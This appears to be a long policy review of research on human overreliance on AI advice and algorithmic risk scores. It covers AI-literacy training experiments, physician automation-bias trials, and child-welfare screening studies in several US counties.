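Officials who review AI advice also have to judge how well they are reviewing it. In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) gave 246 people 20 logic questions from the American law school admission test and let them use ChatGPT. Participants scored about three points higher than people in an earlier study who worked without AI, but overestimated their scores by about four points. A second study with 452 people replicated these findings.

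People who claimed more technical understanding of AI overestimated their performance more. In Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, one of the researchers says that "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence", which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports. The correlation in the first study was 0.21, which accounts for about 4% of the variation between people, and the other two parts of the literacy questionnaire, critical appraisal and practical use, had no significant link to overestimation. People also rated their own literacy, and those who overrate it may also overrate their test scores.

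AI literacy was not significantly related to participants' actual scores, or to how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. On a scale of 0 to 100, their average confidence was 82 when they were right and 77 when they were wrong. A manager who used confidence ratings to decide which of an official's decisions to check would gain little.

Overconfidence isn't universal, and it may depend on the task. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), an experiment with 704 people, all five groups underestimated their scores on a six-question final test. Some groups received feedback on their own thinking, rewards for effort, or both, but none of these significantly changed how accurately people predicted their scores.

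### Four minutes, two hours and four weeks

Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, gave Estonian pupils in their final year of school a text that took about four minutes to read. It explained how ChatGPT produces text, showed examples of its mistakes and gave tips for using it. A control group read only a general introduction. All 36 pupils then worked through eight mathematical puzzles and decided for each whether to use ChatGPT's answer, which was wrong for half the puzzles.

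Pupils who had read the full text accepted 49% of the wrong answers, compared with 56% in the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But they also rejected 37% of the right answers, compared with 19% in the control group, and this difference was statistically significant. They seem to have become more suspicious without getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

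The paper's title is stronger than its evidence supports. Because there were so few pupils, the results are compatible with anything from a 27-point decrease in the acceptance of wrong answers to a 13-point increase. The estimate for right answers is also imprecise, with a plausible range of about 2 to 33 points.

If we take the averages at face value, the text prevented 7 mistakes for every 100 wrong answers and caused 18 for every 100 right ones. It would therefore improve decisions only where more than about 70% of the advice was wrong. In an office where 100 of every 1,000 recommendations are wrong, staff who reacted like these pupils would accept 7 fewer wrong recommendations and reject about 160 more right ones.

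Even when the pupils rejected a wrong answer, they usually didn't find the right one. They solved the puzzle in only 22 of 69 such cases (32%), while guessing among the four remaining options would have produced 25%. A caseworker who rightly distrusts a score has the same difficulty if she doesn't know the correct decision.

Puppart and Aru cite earlier experiments with better results. In a 2023 experiment by Morrill and Noetel, a five-minute text reduced both overreliance and underreliance. In a 2021 experiment by Chiang and Yin, people relied less on a model's wrong advice after reading a short warning that the model performed worse on unfamiliar data. From that warning, people could learn when to doubt the model, whereas much of the Estonian text gave reasons to doubt ChatGPT in general. This may be why the Estonian text also led pupils to reject good answers.

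*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) similarly recommends that literacy teaching include plain descriptions of how a model is likely to behave, since everyday users may not know what an accuracy of 85% on a technical test means for them. Telling a caseworker that a score is often wrong for people on irregular shifts would be more useful than explaining machine learning.

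Two hours of practice seems to have helped more than four minutes of reading. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) ran a workshop for French pupils aged 13 to 15. In small groups, the pupils received a goal and a prompt, predicted whether the prompt would produce a good answer, tried it, judged the answer and revised the prompt if necessary. Two days later they solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of the prompts left out information the chatbot needed.

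| | Attended the workshop | Did not attend |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted poor prompts | 52% | 67% |
| Accepted good prompts | 74% | 79% |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting a poor prompt | 59% | 28% |
| Average final score, out of 20 | 11.4 | 10.3 |

The pupils who attended the workshop also judged the chatbot's answers more accurately. The difference between the groups for good prompts could be due to chance, so there is no clear sign of the indiscriminate suspicion that Puppart and Aru found. Pupils who had not attended gave answers about four points worse when they rejected a good prompt than when they accepted one. Those who had attended showed no such drop, apparently because they could replace the rejected prompt with a decent one of their own.

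Clerc and colleagues assigned whole classes by timetable rather than at random, so the two groups may have differed from the start. They also excluded 27 pupils who attended the workshop but missed the test. If those pupils were weaker than average, their absence would make the workshop look more effective than it was. Pupils who attended were not significantly better at telling good prompts from poor ones. Clerc and colleagues suggest that the workshop mainly taught pupils to act on doubts they already had, which would be valuable for officials too.

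Pupils' ratings of their own knowledge and attitudes barely correlated with their final scores (0.01). This is another reason not to judge a government course by how confident its participants feel afterwards.

In *Learning to evaluate generative AI advice*, Xiong (2026) reports a larger trial in Chongqing, China, that taught a checking procedure called TRACE in four weekly 45-minute sessions. Students using TRACE define the decision, review the evidence, compare alternatives, clarify their criteria, and then act and update their judgment. Xiong randomly assigned 24 classes, with 480 vocational students in all, to AI with TRACE, AI alone, TRACE alone or neither. The TRACE classes got full written prompts at first and fewer each week.

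The main test of reliance gave students ten pieces of advice. Some were right, and others contained a factual error, ignored a constraint, conflicted with the person's values or lacked enough information. To pass an item, students had to respond appropriately to the advice, reach a sound judgment and explain it. This task is much closer to an analyst's work than a puzzle with one right answer would be.

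The registration contains no results. Xiong registered the trial in August 2026, after it had ended, so no public record from before the trial shows which outcomes he planned to emphasise. Students who had AI with TRACE were also more likely to complete the reliance test (95%) than those who had AI alone (86%), which could bias a comparison between the two groups.

### Doctors who had taken a course

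*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan in summer 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Each physician diagnosed six fictitious cases and could look at ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put serious errors into three of the six recommendations.

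According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. Physicians given flawed recommendations averaged 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those given sound ones, and their first-choice diagnosis was correct in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5%. The flawed recommendations contained errors in only three of the six cases. If those errors did not affect the other three cases, they must have lowered the rate of correct diagnoses by about 29 percentage points in the cases where they appeared.

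The trial shows that these physicians could still be misled by bad advice after 20 hours of training, but without an untrained group it can't show how much the training helped. Automation bias may also explain only part of the gap in scores. The comparison group saw correct answers, so a physician who noticed every error and then had to work alone could still have scored lower. A third group without ChatGPT would have shown how much of the gap came from following wrong advice and how much from not having right advice.

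Subject knowledge may help people reject wrong advice more than knowledge of AI does. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings after a right suggestion | Correct ratings after a wrong suggestion |
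|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did about equally well when the suggestions were right, so an employer who saw only those results could not tell how differently the groups would handle wrong ones. Experience helped when the suggestion was wrong, but even the most experienced readers then got more than half of the mammograms wrong. In the food-assistance experiment, by contrast, caseworkers' years of experience made little difference. Years in a job may be a poor measure of knowledge, particularly if the rules keep changing or staff never find out which of their decisions were mistaken.

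### Changing the task instead

An employer can also change what people see and when they see it. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been in general tests, along with a coloured traffic light and a rating from three other language models for each recommendation.

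Physicians who saw these warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9. Everyone had AI training, so this gain was on top of any benefit from the training. The traffic light works like the "defeaters" that Buijsman and Veluwenkamp recommend, because it gives people a reason to doubt particular recommendations. However, the trial can't separate the traffic light's effect from that of the general accuracy figure.

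A warning of this sort can fail if all the models behind it misread the same benefit rule. The caseworker would then see a green light next to a wrong answer and have less reason to open the file. Agencies would need to test the warnings on their own cases, including how often a green light appears next to a wrong answer.

Another option is to have people decide before they see the advice. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which laypeople and physicians deferred more to an AI system when they saw its recommendation first. A caseworker could record her provisional decision before the score appears, and an analyst could list what he expects a brief to cover before he reads it. This takes time on every case, including the many in which the advice is right. Horowitz and Kahn's participants answered before they saw any advice, so their results may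 understate how much people rely on a system that shows its answer first.

Adding explanations to AI advice is popular, but *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) reviews earlier studies and concludes that explanations alone do not reduce overreliance. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes research in which explanations made people trust right and wrong suggestions alike, while sources helped them accept the right ones and reject the wrong ones. It also cites evidence that people rely less on wrong answers when a model expresses uncertainty, although the effect depends on the wording.

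These experiments don't compare teaching directly with a change to the task, so they don't show which is the better investment. Changing the task can direct staff's doubt to the advice most likely to be wrong, and it doesn't rely on them remembering a course they took months ago. General teaching can direct doubt in this way only if it covers the particular tool. But staff still have to work out the right answer once a warning light turns red, so agencies can't use the light as a substitute for knowledge of the subject.

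### From pupils, programmers and doctors to civil servants

The table below covers the experiments on AI literacy that varied the quality of the advice or prompts, together with the physician trial that changed the task. Few of them report overreliance and underreliance separately, even though a lesson can reduce one and increase the other.

| Study | Participants | Teaching | Share of advice that was wrong | Overreliance | Underreliance |
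|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and Kahn | 9,000 adults in nine countries | None | Right or wrong at random | Not reported separately | Not reported separately |
| Leffrang and colleagues | 542 US programmers | None | Good or bad, depending on group and task | Lower with more AI literacy | Probably higher with more AI literacy |
| Puppart and Aru | 36 Estonian pupils | About 4 minutes | Half | 49% taught, 56% untaught | 37% taught, 19% untaught |
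| Clerc and colleagues | 116 French pupils | 2 hours | Half of the prompts were poor | Accepted poor prompts: 52% taught, 67% untaught | Rejected good prompts: 26% taught, 21% untaught |
| Xiong | 480 Chinese students | 3 hours over four weeks | Ten items, right and faulty | No results published | No results published |
| *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* | 44 physicians | 20 hours for everyone | Half in one group, none in the other | Scores 11.6 points lower with flawed advice | Not measured |
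| Qazi and colleagues | 72 physicians | AI training for everyone | Half | Scores 7.6 points higher with warnings | Not measured |

The physicians are the closest match to the caseworker, because they are trained professionals who compare advice with the facts of a case. If they were still vulnerable to wrong advice after 20 hours of teaching, a one-hour module is unlikely to protect her from it. But the physicians were free to ignore ChatGPT, and no manager was counting how often they did. A caseworker may recognise that a score is wrong and follow it anyway because her managers expect her to.

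Programmers get faster feedback on bad advice than officials do. Code that refers to a nonexistent column usually fails when someone runs it, so programmers quickly learn which suggestions to distrust. A caseworker who wrongly suspends a payment may never find out unless the claimant appeals. Years of seeing bad code fail may help explain why AI-literate programmers' mistrust is partly accurate. If so, teaching officials the same facts about AI would not give them the same judgment.

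The pupils' results are more useful to governments for designing a course than for predicting how large its effects would be. Practice at checking answers looks more promising than reading about AI's failings, and a course should test both whether people reject bad advice and whether they still accept good advice. Teenagers solving puzzles for a study have little at stake. Clerc and colleagues tested their pupils after only two days, and neither study shows what an official would remember six months later.

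In most of these experiments, half of the advice was wrong, which is probably far more than an agency would tolerate from a system in daily use. Errors may be harder to notice when they occur in one case in 20 rather than one in two, especially after the system has been right for weeks. A trial for civil servants would need a realistic error rate and enough cases per person to measure both kinds of mistake.

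The analyst's work is even further from what most researchers have tested. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* notes that earlier studies of overreliance mainly used multiple-choice decisions with right and wrong answers. Researchers could test whether a course helps analysts question how a brief frames a problem by giving them accurate briefs that omit an explanation or conflict with the minister's aims. Xiong did something similar with students, giving them advice that ignored a constraint or conflicted with someone's values.

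## Field trials and case records from systems in use

No agency would knowingly give its staff wrong advice about real people, so researchers can't easily run a trial with realistic errors and real cases. The closest evidence comes from American child protection agencies. Several have let researchers study what happened when staff could see a risk score for some cases but not others, and one accidentally showed its staff wrong scores for two and a half years.

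Staff face a similar decision in most of these studies. A teacher, doctor, police officer or neighbour reports that a child may be suffering abuse or neglect, and staff decide, often within minutes, whether to send an investigator. They can't visit every family. An investigation can be frightening and intrusive for a family that has done nothing wrong, but a missed case can end in a child's death.

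### Teams that used the score without following it

Grimon and Mills (2026), in *Better Together?*, report a trial in one of Colorado's largest counties that ran from November 2020 to March 2022. It covered 4,681 children named in 2,832 referrals (reports to the child welfare agency's hotline). Each weekday morning, teams of about five social workers discussed the latest referrals and decided which families to investigate. For a random half of households, they could also see a score from 1 to 20 for the predicted chance that the agency would remove the child from home within two years. A score of 20 meant a 48% chance of removal, and a score of 15 meant 14%.

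The score summarised the family's past contact with the agency, nearly all of which the workers could look up themselves. It did not take the new allegation into account. Before the trial, the agency used examples to train staff not to decide on the score alone. A child with no history but a clear allegation of sexual abuse would get a low score, even though state law required an investigation. A child with a long history might get a high score even if the new report didn't describe abuse or neglect.

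Workers wrote down the score in at least 73% of the cases where they could see it. They investigated about 30% of children whether or not they had the tool, and did not investigate high-scoring children more often than before. A manager who counted how often teams departed from the score might have concluded that they ignored it.

Yet the children whose teams had the score came to less harm. Grimon and Mills's index of six types of hospital visit associated with maltreatment was 0.05 standard deviations lower in this group. Injury admissions fell by 21%, from about 17 to 13 per 100 children. The share of children with extremely high harm fell from 1.5% to about 0.6%.

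These results are encouraging but not conclusive. If the tool made no difference, chance would produce changes at least this large about 5% of the time for the index and about 7% of the time for injuries. The researchers had chosen the six types of visit in advance, but not the way they combined them or the comparison of extreme cases. They found no clear change in how often the children were reported again or removed from home, though the trial was too small to detect even a fairly large change in removals.

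A score could help even people who did not follow it. For example, one family might score 19 because of a long history, though an investigator visited last month and today's caller reports only that a child missed school. Another might score 8, though the caller describes a fresh bruise and a violent new partner. A rule based on the score would send an investigator to the first family, but a team that knows what the score leaves out can send one to the second, where a visit is more likely to help.

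The records fit this account. Children whom the teams decided not to investigate later came to less harm if the team had the score, which suggests that teams with the score were better at recognising who was safe. Among the children they did investigate, the share found to have an injury rose from 6% to 11%. Teams with the tool also wrote more often in their notes about siblings, custody and whether a concern was new or old. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score spared workers some of the work of piecing together a family's history, so they could concentrate on what had changed. Nearly all the benefit came from complex cases, such as those where the notes recorded uncertainty.

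Meeting notes reveal little about how people reason, and less than the recorded caseworker discussions from Douglas County, also in Colorado. Grimon and Mills also can't rule out that seeing a score, whatever its value, simply reminded teams to think about family history.

The researchers could not test the algorithm alone, because the law sometimes requires an investigation even when the score is low. Instead, they simulated a rule that investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. They assumed, in the algorithm's favour, that children the rule passed over would have been no worse off without the investigation they actually received. Teams with the tool still did slightly better than the simulated rule, but the difference could be due to chance. The simulated rule would also have investigated more Hispanic and low-income families than the workers did. The paper's claim that people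 and algorithm together would outperform automation is therefore plausible but depends on a simulation.

The arrangement probably matters as much as the model. Workers knew they had information that the score lacked, and they discussed each case until they all agreed. The caseworker in the benefits office also has such information, since her file shows that the claimant reported every change on time. But unless her screen shows what the score of 82 covers, she can't tell whether the model has already taken those reports into account.

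### The same kind of score at other decision points

A second randomised trial produced different results. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, studied 4,752 child referrals over 14 months in Northampton County, Pennsylvania. Supervisors decided which cases needed closer scrutiny, and for some cases they saw a risk score alongside the usual records. When supervisors saw the score, children at the highest predicted risk received more services and more foster-care placements, while little changed for children at lower risk. The children had fewer maltreatment reports afterwards, and the researchers found no evidence that racial disparities had widened.

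In Northampton, unlike in Colorado, the score shifted action towards the children it rated most at risk. The measures of success also differ. A fall in later reports may mean that children were safer, but reports may also fall because children in foster care have less contact with the parents whom earlier callers were worried about. Grimon and Mills consider repeat reports a noisy measure because the number depends on who sees the child and how readily that person calls. In their trial, the estimated number of repeat reports from police fell and the number from schools rose slightly, though neither change was statistically significant. Hospital records are more independent of the agency, but they miss neglect that never leads to a hospital visit.

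Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, studied a large county in the western United States that introduced a similar tool in December 2021. Because of a technical limitation, teams that met in the morning could see the score and those that met in the afternoon could not. Teams could close a referral, send it for an informal assessment or open a formal investigation. The researchers report that the tool made teams less likely to investigate low-risk families and more likely to choose the informal assessment. It had no such effect for high-risk families, and its influence faded even as more teams consulted it.

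This evidence is much weaker than a randomised trial. The abstract describes a comparison of morning and afternoon teams before and after the tool arrived, but the paper's discussion of limitations explains that unreliable timestamps made this impossible. After the tool arrived, morning teams investigated 48% of referrals and afternoon teams 37%, although average risk was the same. Without reliable earlier figures, nobody can tell whether morning teams had always investigated more. The results for repeat reports conflict. One comparison shows fewer of them where teams used the tool, while another shows the share of children with repeat reports rising from 51% to 56%.

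| Study | Who saw the score | What they decided | Where decisions changed | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grimon and Mills | Teams of about five | Whether to investigate | Which children they chose, but not towards high scores | Fewer injury admissions |
| Baron and colleagues | Supervisors | Which cases needed closer scrutiny | Children at highest predicted risk | Fewer maltreatment reports |
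| Haim and Vaithianathan | Teams of up to four | Whether to investigate, and how formally | Lower-risk families, for a time | Conflicting results |

The point at which staff use the score may explain part of the difference. When a hotline report has just arrived, the most important information is often the allegation itself, which the Colorado score ignored. A supervisor deciding how closely to watch a case may have more use for a prediction based on the family's history. This is only a hypothesis, because the counties also differed in their tools, teams and laws. Using a score later also does not guarantee a better result. Haim and Vaithianathan cite two studies of scores used after a referral had led to an investigation. One found that effects on poorer families differed between counties in the same state. The other, covering 121 counties, found no clear reduction in later maltreatment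 assessments.

The way a score is displayed may also affect decisions. In the western county, the screen showed the score with a colour from green to red. Referrals just above the line between orange and red were more likely to be formally investigated than those just below it, although their predicted risk was almost identical. This suggests that some teams interpreted red as a recommendation, which the agency had never intended. But this result could be a fluke, because the researchers tested four such lines, found no effect at most of them, and found one effect in the opposite direction.

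Rhema Vaithianathan, who co-wrote this study, also led the development of the tool in Grimon and Mills's trial. Much of the evidence on these scores comes from people connected with their development, so independent trials are especially valuable.

### Scores that were wrong for two and a half years

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, introduced the best-known of these tools in August 2016. A call screener takes the report, looks up the family's records and then sees a score from 1 to 20. During the period researchers studied, a score of 18 or more for the risk of removal from home triggered a "mandatory" flag, and the screener then needed a supervisor's approval to close the case without an investigation.

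Some of the scores were wrong because database queries returned zeros for facts that were in the records, which could leave a parent's history out of the calculation. Cheng and Chouldechova (2022) report in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* that the fault lasted until February 2019 and that screeners did not know about it. They could still open the databases that held the correct information.

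De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used the fault to study how screeners respond to wrong advice. They recalculated the scores the tool should have shown and found that most were the same as, or close to, the scores screeners saw.

Screeners often made good decisions when the displayed score was too low. Among referrals with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher, but only about 30% of the others. Investigators then opened a case for services in more than half of the first group and 15% of the second, so the extra investigations seem to have been justified. Families who should have had a mandatory flag were about as likely to be investigated when the flag was missing as when it appeared.

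The evidence on scores that were too high is less clear. Screeners investigated 66% of all referrals that displayed a mandatory flag and 57% of those where the flag was a mistake, which suggests that they corrected some of the errors. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, a longer paper by the same three researchers, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, compared wrongly flagged families with similar families who had no flag. The flagged families seemed more likely to be investigated, and those investigations seemed less likely to lead to services, which hints at automation bias.

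Both results can be true if screeners were less persuaded by a mistaken flag than by a correct one, but more inclined to investigate than if they had seen no flag. But only 41 referrals in the longer study had a mistaken flag, so a percentage based on them could easily be 15 points too high or too low.

The fault also did not affect families at random. Only families with a history could have it erased, so families with scores that were too low differed from the rest in ways a screener could see. The studies therefore can't show that screeners noticed that a score was wrong. Screeners may have reached a sound judgment from the call and the records and given the score little weight.

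Screeners made many good overrides over two and a half years without knowing that the tool was faulty. If they had recognised the fault, they could have reported it and someone could have repaired the tool. The county could have looked for the fault by regularly recalculating a sample of scores from the original records, or by checking whether screeners kept rejecting low scores for families with long histories.

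Cheng and Chouldechova found no evidence that experience helped screeners compensate for the faulty scores. They compared screeners who had handled at least 300 referrals before the tool was introduced and at least 300 afterward with regular staff who had started later. The senior screeners investigated more families, even at the same score, while the newer screeners' decisions followed the score more closely.

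Following the score more closely isn't necessarily worse, since the score was usually about right. But senior screeners had learned to judge a family's records before a score existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether future screeners who had always worked with one would do as well when it failed. The county's three-hour training session covered what predictive modelling is, how the county's model worked and how well it predicted. Nobody compared trained screeners with untrained ones, so the good overrides are not evidence that the training worked.

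Screeners could not correct some of the tool's problems. The first version also predicted whether someone would report the child again. In *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024), the county's human services department explained that it had dropped this prediction because a high score could reflect things other than serious abuse or neglect. However carefully screeners reviewed each case, the tool would still have been predicting the wrong thing. Fixing that required problematisation by people with the authority to redefine the model's purpose.

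### Black and white families in Allegheny County

Black residents make up about 13% of Allegheny County's population, but more than half of its child protection referrals involve a Black child. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, examined 79,725 referrals from 2010 to 2019, mostly about neglect. Before the county introduced its algorithmic screening tool, screeners were 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate a referral involving a Black child than one involving a white child. That gap narrowed by 3.3 points afterward. The gap in removals from home within three months also narrowed, by about 1.7 points, although that estimate is less certain.

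The effect was largest for referrals with the highest scores, where the gap in investigations shrank by 6 points, or about 65%. Investigation was the default for most of these families. Before the tool, some screeners treated Black and white families much more differently than their colleagues did, and this variation among screeners also shrank. A default that is hard to override may therefore have limited both prejudiced and well-informed overrides.

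Rittenhouse and colleagues found little sign that the narrower gap left children worse off, for example because screeners had stopped investigating Black children who needed help. They counted a case as missed if screeners closed it and the agency removed a child within six months. Missed cases fell by 22% for white families and 11% for Black families. Investigations that substantiated no allegation fell by 18% for both groups. But the measure of missed cases depends on removals, which the same agency decides on and which may also be biased.

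Fogliato and colleagues reached a different conclusion about the tool's effect. In their data from 2015 to 2017, screeners investigated 68% of referrals involving Black children and 59% of other referrals before the tool was introduced, and 62% and 53% afterwards, so the gap stayed at 9 points. Neither team found that the tool had widened the gap. They studied different years, excluded different referrals and defined the comparison group differently, any of which might explain why their findings differ.

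Fogliato and colleagues calculate that if the county had relied on the score alone and investigated the families with the highest displayed scores, it would have investigated 66% of referrals involving Black children and 51% of the rest, a gap of 15 percentage points. Screeners reduced this gap by considering things other than the score. They responded to changes in the score in much the same way for both groups, so the reduction did not come from treating the score differently by race.

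Grimon and Mills also report that the tool reduced disparities in Colorado, but their evidence for this is much weaker. Teams without the score investigated low-scoring Black children far more often than other children with similar scores, and this gap nearly disappeared when teams had the score. But only 170 children in the trial were Black, and some of the groups compared had as few as 23 children. The estimated reductions in health disparities are large but could be due to chance. Earlier versions of the paper reported that these reductions were highly significant, but the researchers withdrew that result after finding a software error.

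### What an override rate can show

Screeners in Allegheny County investigated 66% of referrals with a mandatory flag, so they and their supervisors overrode about a third of the flags, a high rate for a recommendation called mandatory. In Colorado, an override rate would have no clear meaning, because the tool gave a score and never recommended an action.

Override rates elsewhere can be far lower. Poland's employment offices used a system that sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could receive. Staff could change the profile, but *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz, 2015) reported that they did so in fewer than one case in a hundred.

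A low override rate is a good reason to investigate, but it does not prove that staff deferred to the system. Suppose three offices each override 5 of every 1,000 recommendations. In the first, the system made 6 mistakes and staff corrected 5 of them. In the second, it made 150 mistakes and staff also corrected 5. In the third, all 5 overrides replaced a correct recommendation with a wrong one.

A low override rate can mean that staff changed the input instead of the output. An official who knows which answers produce a certain profile can reword a client's answers before running the system, and the log will record that she accepted the recommendation. A high rate may reflect a badly chosen threshold that staff have learned to ignore.

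Approval requirements also affect the override rate. In Allegheny County, screeners needed a supervisor's approval to close a case flagged as high-risk. Later versions of the tool also recommended closing some low-risk cases, but screeners could investigate those without approval. The difference is understandable because leaving a child in danger is usually a worse mistake than making an unnecessary visit. But it also makes investigation the easier choice for a busy screener who is unsure.

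The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, uses a tool to prioritise immigration cases. According to the campaign group Privacy International, officials must write a reason when they reject one of the tool's recommendations, but not when they accept one. If so, accepting is always quicker. In the data-labelling experiment described earlier, people corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort.

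Haim and Vaithianathan suggest that agencies could deliberately add such a requirement, so that teams would investigate every high-risk referral unless they gave reasons not to. They want to stop staff from returning to old habits once a tool is no longer new, and the Allegheny results suggest that a default can change decisions where a score alone may not. However, having to give reasons discourages good overrides as well as bad ones. It also leaves the agency with written reasons only from people who disagreed, so a later reviewer can't tell whether those who agreed had checked anything.

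An agency could ask officials for a short reason in a random sample of cases, whether they accepted or rejected the advice. This would take less work than explaining every decision, and it would not make agreeing easier than disagreeing. Several other records would help to show whether officials had good reason to agree or simply deferred.

| Record | What it helps to show |
|---|---|
| The official's provisional decision, made before seeing the advice | Whether the advice changed the decision |
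| Which documents the official opened, and when | Whether there was any check before the decision |
| The advice and warnings on the screen at the time | What the official could have known |
| A fresh review of a sample of accepted and rejected advice | How many errors staff caught, missed or introduced |
| What happened to people after each decision | Whether overrides led to better results |

The fresh review is the most useful of these, provided the reviewers don't know what the system advised. An agency that reviewed only overrides would learn how often staff wrongly rejected advice, but it would miss every wrong recommendation they accepted. Opening a document is weak evidence of thought, and staff who know that managers are counting clicks can easily click more.

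Simply comparing later outcomes when officials accept and reject advice can mislead, because the missing outcomes differ between the two groups. If screeners close a case, the agency may never learn whether the child was in danger. If a caseworker suspends a payment, she can't observe whether the claimant would have been overpaid. Randomly assigning cases to different officials can help, because officials then receive similar cases, and where their decisions differ, the results reveal some of the missing outcomes.

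### When overrides make decisions worse

A study of American bail judges provides the strongest evidence that overriding an algorithm does not necessarily improve decisions. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) examined judges who could depart from an algorithm's recommendation when deciding whether to release defendants before trial. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better.

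This contradicts the Colorado results less directly than it might seem. A judge usually decides alone, while members of the Colorado teams had to persuade one another. The judges' results also rest on how well they predicted misconduct before trial, which the algorithm was built to predict. The Colorado teams were choosing families for whom an investigation would help, which the score did not measure. People seem more likely to improve on an algorithm when they know something relevant that it lacks, or when its prediction is only part of what they must decide. But extra information can also mislead. Judges see things the algorithm doesn't, such as how a defendant behaves in court, and most of them gained nothing from it.

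Overrides can be unfair as well as inaccurate. Cheng and Chouldechova describe research by Alex Albright on Kentucky, where the recommended default for moderate-risk defendants was release without a cash payment. Judges overrode it more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones, and racial disparities grew. According to De-Arteaga and colleagues, judges in Maryland were more likely to follow mistaken sentencing recommendations for violent offences when the mistake made the sentence too short, and tended to discount recommendations that were too long.

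The average for the bail judges also obscures the fact that some of them beat the algorithm when they override it, while most do not. Banning overrides would prevent many bad decisions but also lose these judges' good ones. Encouraging every judge to override more would probably lead the majority to do more damage. A court would do better to find out which judges override well, and in what kinds of case, and then train or reassign the rest.

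Officials can't learn this from their own experience if nobody tells them how their cases ended. Rittenhouse and colleagues note that before the tool arrived, Allegheny's screeners never heard what happened to the families they had investigated or turned away.

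## What observation and interviews show inside agencies

An agency's records can show that a team overrode a score, but they seldom show what its members said to each other first. To learn that, researchers have to observe officials at work or interview them afterwards, and most have only done interviews. Researchers can interview officials in offices where nobody has run a trial, but what an official remembers, or is willing to tell a stranger, may differ from what she did.

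### Recorded meetings in Douglas County

For *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) obtained transcripts of child protection teams deciding real cases. Douglas County, Colorado, filmed 52 meetings for the researchers, and 41 of the recordings were usable. The transcripts cover 207 referrals. Teams spent about 12 minutes on the average referral, though some took one minute and others 40.

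The county gave randomly chosen teams access to a risk score like the one in Grimon and Mills's Colorado trial. The score ran from 1 to 20 and did not take the new report into account. Children with scores below 9 had less than a 5% chance of being removed from home within two years, compared with 35% for those with a score of 20. The model used 460 facts from records of earlier referrals and public benefits. Teams read the family's history and the new report, discussed them and reached a provisional decision before looking at the score.

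If the score matched a team's decision, the team moved on to the next family. The researchers found no case in which a team questioned a score it agreed with. This is a weakness because the decision and the score both drew on the family's past referrals. If those records left something out, the two could easily agree and both be wrong.

Teams also ignored scores in the middle of the range. One worker called a 12 "a very neutral number", and another team was indifferent to an 8, which meant a chance of removal below 5%. The screen showed these percentages, but the workers discussed only the score out of 20, so they may have read an 8 as a middling risk rather than a low one.

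Teams discussed the tool longest when an unexpected score contradicted their decision. Workers then usually looked for what was wrong with the score. Their criticisms fell into three groups, some better founded than others.

| Criticism of the score | Example from the meetings | How well founded it was |
|---|---|---|
| Too much weight on the past | A team closed a referral scored 19 because the agency had already investigated the old concerns | The score did come only from past records |
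| Too much weight on certain risks | Workers blamed alcohol for the high score of a family whose parents had been sober for two weeks | A guess, because the workers did not know the weights |
| No knowledge of context | A team said that a score reflected allegations against a parent the child did not stay with overnight, and missed a new step-parent | Plausible, because the step-parent appeared in the new report |

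The workers had all taken a three-hour course on what the score included, but some admitted that they had not read the training materials, and others did not know which records the model used. One expected a high score because a parent had a criminal history. The team could see court records that the model did not use, and workers mostly missed this difference. A team can override a score without knowing this, but if it complained that the model gave criminal records too much weight, the developers could dismiss the complaint at once.

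Eiermann and colleagues found only two decisions that changed in response to a high score. In one, a team had decided to close a report of physical abuse that lacked important details. After seeing a score of 16, a worker pointed out that nobody could rule out abuse as the cause of the child's cuts, and the team reversed its decision. In the other, a team had closed a report of sexual abuse because the child already had an open case. A score of 20 made one worker uncomfortable, so the team messaged the colleagues handling that case and proposed a joint investigation. Both changes led to more scrutiny of a family, but the transcripts can't show whether either decision was better than the one it replaced.

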